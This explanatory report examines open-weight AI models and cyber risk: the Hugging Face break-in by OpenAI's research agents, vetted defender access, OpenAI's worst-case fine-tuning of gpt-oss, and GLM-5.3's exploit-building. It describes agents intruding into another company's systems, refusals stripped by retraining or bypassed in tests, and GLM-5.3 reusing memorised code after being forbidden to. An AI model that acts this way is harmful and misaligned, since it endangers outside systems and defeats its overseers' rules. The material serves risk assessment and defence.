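OpenAI had kept the weights of its research model private, but that did not protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did, even though developers often present control over a model as the main safety advantage of keeping it closed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. A rule about publishing weights would have made no difference, because the danger arose during testing, before any decision about release.

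OpenAI's control of the research model did help after the break-in. The company deactivated and encrypted the model, barred its researchers from using it, and gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. If a stranger had run a downloaded model on private machines, nobody could have recalled it, and Hugging Face might never have found out who attacked it or why.

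### The case for arming defenders

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng called the incident a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but compares AI to a hammer, whose effects depend more on the user than on the design. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to look at malicious code or its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. Delangue's business depends on open models. In its disclosure, the company was more cautious, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

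The security researcher Joshua Saxe had made the most developed version of the argument about ten days before the break-in, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which lets them check it with AI before releasing it. He says skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so defenders have more to gain from better tools. He adds that AI that can write convincing scam messages has been available for years without transforming crime.

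Much of this supports wide access to closed models with monitoring to catch abuse, which Saxe also wants. He thinks serious attackers will mostly avoid monitored services. His separate case for open weights is largely about China. He fears that if American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the democratic world will run its servers with models under Beijing's indirect control, which he considers worse than the help that open weights give attackers. By that reasoning, Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model is a warning as well as a success. Running GLM-5.2 in-house kept the data private, but it couldn't show whether the model had hidden flaws.

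### Attackers get the same tools

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, thinks Delangue overstates the case for open models. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. SaferAI also gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them. Criminals therefore have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face, and the number of defenders matters less if most of them are slow to use that freedom.

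*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this disagreement into a calculation. Suppose a developer withholds a model and a group finds substitutes at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the group has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Publishing the model raises that chance to 1, an increase of e^(−*λt*). The table gives the results for one year, using the rates Commey assumes.

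| Group | Assumed rate *λ* | Chance of a substitute after a year | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers, such as state agencies | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 100 points |

On these figures, withholding a model holds back defenders more than the skilled attackers it is meant to stop, as Saxe and Delangue would expect. But publishing it helps amateur attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Whether publishing is better overall then depends on how much harm amateurs can do and how well defenders use their tools. Commey finds that either publishing or withholding can be better, depending on the values assumed. The Hugging Face case doesn't provide those values. It shows that an open model can help a well-equipped defender, but not how often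 that happens or how many attacks the same model assists. Kapoor and Narayanan also think it is too early to say whether AI agents will favour attackers or defenders.

### Special access for vetted defenders

Closed developers offer to relax their safeguards for defenders after checking who they are. The check is needed because anyone, including an attacker, can type a claim of permission.

OpenAI's programme, called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals for work such as incident response and malware analysis, which is what Hugging Face needed. Red adds specialised hacking models and is generally open only to approved organisations. According to OpenAI's guide, Blue users still face the standard safeguards on the company's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and may still be turned down.

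OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the refusals. Brockman advises organisations to get approval and practise before they need it, while Hugging Face recommends having a tested model ready to run in-house. An application made during an attack could easily come too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) within seven business days, and OpenAI's agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face in three days. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, which could put off a company whose logs are full of stolen passwords.

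In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic describes another approach, which is to build Mythos 5 into other companies' security products. Users receive a patch or an alert but can't instruct the model, so a criminal would find it much harder to steer the model towards an attack.

All these schemes aim to give defenders a head start, which Lawfare warns will mean nothing if they waste it. Commey's model suggests how easily they could. Let *μ* be the rate at which chosen defenders get their protection working, *λ* the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the time until general release. The chance that a defender is ready before both is

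*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

With a six-month head start and Commey's rate for skilled attackers, a defender that takes a month on average to prepare has a 93% chance of being ready in time, while one that averages six months has a 52% chance.

### Who the programmes leave out

By June 2026, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, which still left out most of the world, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes concern that most governments, central banks and other organisations could come to depend on American firms for their security. Anthropic has since widened its programme, but it may refuse applicants because of the legal environment in their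 country, or because they mainly serve the police, the military or intelligence agencies. It reviews applications for its highest tier with the US government. After the Fable 5 restriction in June, a foreign bank has good reason to doubt that such access will last.

R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that tiered access leaves smaller organisations behind without keeping capable models from attackers. Just Security points to schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford modern defences or replace old systems. It expects many of them to move to services run by a few large companies with early access to the best models, which would improve their security but concentrate responsibility for it.

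Open weights are most useful to skilled defenders who lack approval, such as a foreign bank's security team or an independent researcher whose application has failed. Downloading GLM-5.2 would not make a small hospital with no security staff any safer. The hospital would gain more from a product that finds and repairs flaws with little supervision, whether the model inside is open or closed.

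## gpt-oss: testing for the worst case before publishing weights

Whether publishing a model does more harm than good depends partly on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. A developer has to estimate this before release, because it can't take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI published a detailed estimate in August 2025 along with gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI released both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

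### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. Each estimate is for one kind of misuse, because a broad label such as "cybersecurity" covers several threats with different defences. The table follows the paper's example of attackers using AI to find software flaws.

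| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for a flaw they can exploit |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm today | Companies scan their own software, reward people who report flaws, and use several layers of protection |
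| Added risk | What open models change, compared with existing tools or closed models | No known case of attackers automating the search with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders can adapt, perhaps with the same models | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep getting the best tools and actually use them |

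Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low in this case. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent, where open models had already caused clear harm and good defences seemed hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One, on biological weapons, had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. They say an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

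The answers also go out of date. OpenAI's agents have since used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, and open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking. Anyone who repeated the fourth step today would probably reach a more worrying conclusion.

Even an up-to-date answer about the risk would not settle whether to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh that risk against the benefits and covers only threats people have already thought of.

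### The case for caution

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put more weight on the fact that publication is irreversible. They expected that some highly capable models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, though they did not claim this of any 2023 model. They wanted developers to choose another form of release when the risks of publishing outweighed the benefits.

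Seger and colleagues' argument depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing ordinary software as open source tends to help defenders, because volunteers find flaws and users install the fixes. Seger and colleagues expect advanced AI to be different, because flaws in a model take a long time to study and often have no simple fix. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the flawed one.

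They also think developers can often get the benefits of openness in other ways. For example, outside researchers can study a model through a special interface. A developer could let only a few approved users run a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and everyone else could still benefit from the medicines.

The two papers differ mainly over the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence that open models add to a risk before anyone treats them as the cause. Seger and colleagues want the developer to show that publishing a model is worth the risk before doing so, because publication can't be undone. Seger's approach makes more sense for the most capable models, because clear evidence of a catastrophe might come only after the release that caused it. For weaker models, it could sacrifice real benefits to prevent harms that nobody has demonstrated.

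Both sides, however, want better risk assessments. Seger and colleagues asked developers to test what a model could do after others had altered it, and OpenAI did this with gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, point out that this measures only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested the result.

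OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This budget is generous, given that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

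For comparison, the team used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also used the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | About the same as all three |
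| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests, averaged | – | – | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional hacking challenges | – | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
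| Attacks on simulated networks | – | – | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, provided the outside biology tests. The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but so many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

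OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly improve open models' abilities in biology without significantly advancing them. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these findings.

Judged by Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, the study is strong on the threat and on the difference between gpt-oss and other models, but it covers existing defences and how defenders might adapt in much less detail. It doesn't measure how much more a novice could do with gpt-oss than with a search engine, although OpenAI's definition of High depends on that kind of extra help. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back.

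### Small steps that add up

OpenAI's gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance over other open models if the company had finished testing it earlier. At first OpenAI mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. They were good enough at biology for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in that field.

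The comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because the team did not give the other open models the same further training. That training would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional.

But small gains by a series of developers could add up to a large one. If each developer accepted a gain of 4 points over the best existing open model, the middle of the range SecureBio found, open models would be 20 points more capable after five releases, even though no single release had looked like a major advance. The least cautious developer would also set the standard for the rest, because each model it published would make the next one look less risky by comparison.

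Someone who judges releases by their marginal risk can reply that Kimi K2 would still have been available if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, so OpenAI could prevent only the harm that gpt-oss itself would add. This is a good argument about any single release, but it gives no developer a reason to stop releasing weights.

A fixed limit would solve the problem, and OpenAI's High level could serve as one. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so an open model of similar ability would have failed the test. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Later open models such as Kimi K3 are much more capable than gpt-oss, so their developers can't rely on OpenAI's result to show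 that those models are safe.

### Better tools for the same weights

Even a good worst-case test measures only what its designers managed to get the model to do. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have missed some of the model's capabilities, including small training sets and simple software around the model. The weights will still be available when someone develops better methods for drawing out those capabilities.

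An attacker could also avoid most of the cost of retraining by using a model that someone else has retrained. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which anyone could then misuse. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, says OpenAI did not ask it to consider this possibility.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that the test probably overstated what most attackers could do in 2025, because its team used the company's best training methods, which few attackers could match. Better methods would also work on newer models, so an attacker today has little reason to improve gpt-oss when stronger open models such as GLM-5.2 and K3 are available. However, this makes gpt-oss safer only because other developers have since published models that may be more dangerous.

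### Who checks the developer?

OpenAI designed the test, set the pass mark and decided whether its own model had passed, but it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA, which had overstated how well models performed, and to test all the models again. ProtocolQA mattered because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. The review also led OpenAI to add the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have found online.

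But OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

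METR's main remaining complaint is that outsiders don't know what score would count as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat 63%, which only about one in five individual experts exceeded. None reached 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. The same result could look alarming or reassuring depending on which figure OpenAI used as its threshold. METR would like developers to publish fixed thresholds, or at least show any changes to outside reviewers before using them.

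In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target" and say it lacked external oversight. They are right that no outsider could have stopped the release. But they also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI published much of its study, which is partly why it is easier to criticise.

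### How well trained-in safeguards last

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, and the published version refused almost all the questions about biological threats. Wallace and colleagues reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable in general. Özcan and colleagues report that outsiders released hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards after its publication, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of open models. Someone with the necessary skill can therefore remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who lack that skill.

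Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive. Developers have made little progress so far. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. These methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have defeated some of the best ones with as few as ten training examples. A user may also be able to supply the missing information in a request.

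Some tests have also overstated the strength of safeguards. These mistakes may become more serious as models grow, because removing safeguards tends to increase dangerous ability more in larger models.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of the biology model Evo 2 did, seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. Researchers are also working on encrypted weights that only authorised users could run or change, and on models that keep dangerous abilities in separate parts that the developer could withhold. Nobody has yet shown that either of these two methods works for a frontier model.

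OpenAI was therefore right to assume that attackers would remove the refusals. Refusals still help prevent accidents and may discourage casual misuse, but a developer can't count on them to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

### From research problems to release rules

Casper and colleagues identify 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems concern training data, resistance to tampering, tests of altered models, staged release, and ways of tracing models after release. Solving them would require developers to share their methods and test results as well as their weights. The list is a guide for research, not a standard for deciding whether to publish a particular model.

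*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing models in tiers. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Others could use the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology.

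When developers let approved users download a model, a single recipient can leak the weights. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users don't get the advantages of holding their own copy. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough for open release, which would leave most people without access to them.

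Tse and colleagues set out a procedure for tiered release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. A developer assigns each model to one of three zones. It can publish a green model in full, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. It restricts or stages the release of a yellow model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and suspends the release of a red one.

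To choose the zone, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, and what the most skilled of them could make it do. The developer then compares the danger with society's ability to cope. For example, a model with some biological ability might be safer to publish if companies that make DNA to order checked every request for dangerous sequences.

Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a developer gives up control of a model by opening it. They would require worst-case tests like OpenAI's as well as comparisons with existing models. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases in risk has made further releases too dangerous, which would address the main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk.

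However, the framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. It gives no formula for combining the factors and does not require companies to accept an outside verdict. Z.ai also helped write the rules it would apply to its own models.

It also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most thorough tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, this could exempt increasingly powerful open ones from serious testing. A model well below today's best closed models may be more dangerous than gpt-oss was even after OpenAI's worst-case training. A developer would have to test such a model thoroughly against a fixed limit to catch it, however far ahead the best closed models were.

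## GLM-5.3: publishing a model that can write software exploits

In August 2026 Z.ai had to decide whether to publish GLM-5.3, a model whose abilities worried the company. It was much better at writing exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a software flaw into a working attack, than its predecessor GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. Z.ai published the weights after a short delay. Tests by government institutes, security firms and a competitor have since provided good evidence of what the model can do, but there is much less evidence of what people have done with it.

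### An eleven-day delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze.

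By Commey's formula, a defender that takes a month on average to prepare would have only about a 30% chance of being ready within the eleven-day head start, and most defenders had no early access. The delay could also do little for the safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

Anthropic had been more restrictive in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic.

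### A licence condition for the largest hosts

Accounts of the licence differ, partly because Z.ai released two models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a model with 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which fits the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and its own licence. According to noze, that licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review that Z.ai defines and carries out before any commercial use.

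That condition alone keeps GLM-5.3 from meeting the strict definition of open-source AI. It might lead a few very large cloud companies to watch for misuse if Z.ai asks them to, but it does nothing about smaller hosts or criminals who run their own copies.

The cost of hardware is a bigger obstacle for those criminals. At one byte per weight, the full model takes up about 753 gigabytes, so a private copy needs ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which cost about $250,000 at early-2025 prices. An attacker could instead rent the chips or use one of the compressed versions that volunteers published within days. By 2 September, the smaller model, Flash, had 441,348 downloads and the full model had 94,403.

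### What further training added

Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. The company calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But it can't have been a complete surprise, because Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model on security tasks specifically to make it better at finding flaws.

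The table gives some results from the model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in real software. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control. For ExploitGym, the table gives the number of tasks in which the model produced a working exploit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
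|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the closed models at finding software flaws but was well behind them at exploiting them. It still scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a much larger advance for open models than the few points gpt-oss had added in biology. A developer that judged releases by marginal risk could hardly have called this advance small.

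The gain over GLM-5.2 also exposes a weakness in how governments test open models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and rated its hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced that further training had more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled its score on ExploitGym. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a wealthy outsider could in principle have trained them in a similar way. The July assessment tested only the model as published, so it could not show how dangerous somebody else might make it.

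Z.ai's own scores call for some caution. The Italian firm noze points out that Z.ai took the closed models' ExploitGym results from elsewhere. Z.ai also adjusted the test's six-hour limit for each model's usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so the limit doesn't measure actual elapsed time. The model card seems to say that Z.ai divided each model's output by its speed. If so, six hours allowed GLM-5.3 about 2.5 million tokens and K3 only 0.9 million, which would exaggerate GLM-5.3's lead. However, noze thinks the adjustment gave the models equal numbers of tokens.

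Remembered code may also have inflated the scores. The security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models also use remembered code. Researchers could search Olmo 3's training data to see which programs that model already knew, but they can't do this for GLM-5.3 because Z.ai has published only the weights.

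### How to measure a lag in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model of about the same ability and its own release. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so its lag was four months.

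AISI used 70 short tasks that test separate skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest, while the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

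Epoch AI later made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using an index that combines many hacking tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
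| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks because it has fewer networks than short tasks. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

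A lag measures how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to match today's closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought two of the largest jumps that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6, but that figure didn't show how hard the April jumps would be to copy.

The lag also grows daily between releases, and AISI measures it on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. A defender who plans for four months may therefore get more time, or less if the next open model improves unusually fast.

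### Cheap runs and cheap attacks

The open models cost less to run than closed models of similar ability. At advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared models in pairs on short tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

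Low prices let an attacker make more attempts. With $1,000, someone could buy about 11 attempts with Opus and 21 with GLM-5.2. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 20% with Opus (1 − 0.98^11) and 35% with GLM-5.2. The same sum would buy 840 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model got less far into the network than the others, and more attempts don't help if they all fail at the same step. The simulated network also has no alarms, which repeated failures would set off in a real one.

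Results on these networks improved quickly. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By then, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average and the best American models step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company if somebody gave it a way into the network.

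### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. Their own assessment for Anthropic followed on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview built 56.

A difference of six is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about

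√(50 × 0.88 + 56 × 0.86) ≈ 10 exploits.

On this test, an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview about four and a half months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Past lags turned out to be a fair guide to how long the April jump would take to copy, although nobody could have known that in July. Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model by then, so the larger gaps in Z.ai's table don't contradict Anthropic's result.

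Anthropic's testers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. It also had to defend its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But it gained nothing commercially by reporting that a free model had almost caught up with one it had considered too dangerous to sell widely, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

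Testers without Anthropic's stake in the matter found a similar level of ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen comparable progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months earlier.

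### Lambert's claim that little had changed

If GLM-5.3 was about as dangerous as Mythos Preview, its release tested the warnings people gave in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. On 6 October, six weeks after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert wrote that he saw little public evidence of much change. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, though he expected there would have been more incidents, without a sudden jump in risk.

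Lambert's evidence counts against the most dramatic predictions, because everybody would have noticed if attackers had crippled banks or power grids across the world, whichever model they had used. The evidence against a moderate rise in crime is much weaker. Six weeks is not long for criminals to adopt a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in late or keep quiet about it.

His conclusion about April is also harder to support than his observation about October. Defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. If they repaired enough of them, the attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September faced better-protected software than they would have in April. A quiet September could therefore mean either that the warnings were exaggerated or that the head start gave defenders enough time to protect their software.

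Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after the discovery of a run of serious flaws that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how companies build and maintain software, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for it. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted a period of instability without forecasting a catastrophe.

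### How GLM-5.3 turned fixes into attacks on Firefox

One study Lambert discusses is an experiment with the web browser Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes the source code, so a security fix usually becomes public before users receive the updated browser. During this interval, called the patch gap, a skilled attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version.

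Turning a public security fix into a working exploit used to take specialists a lot of time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited.

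GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Z.ai had published the weights before Mozilla released any of the six versions, so the model can't have succeeded by recalling its training data, which might explain some test scores. Neither Z.ai nor the companies that hosted the model intervened.

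The public fixes were not enough to exploit the most recent versions. The model also needed an unreported flaw, which it found again on its own in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

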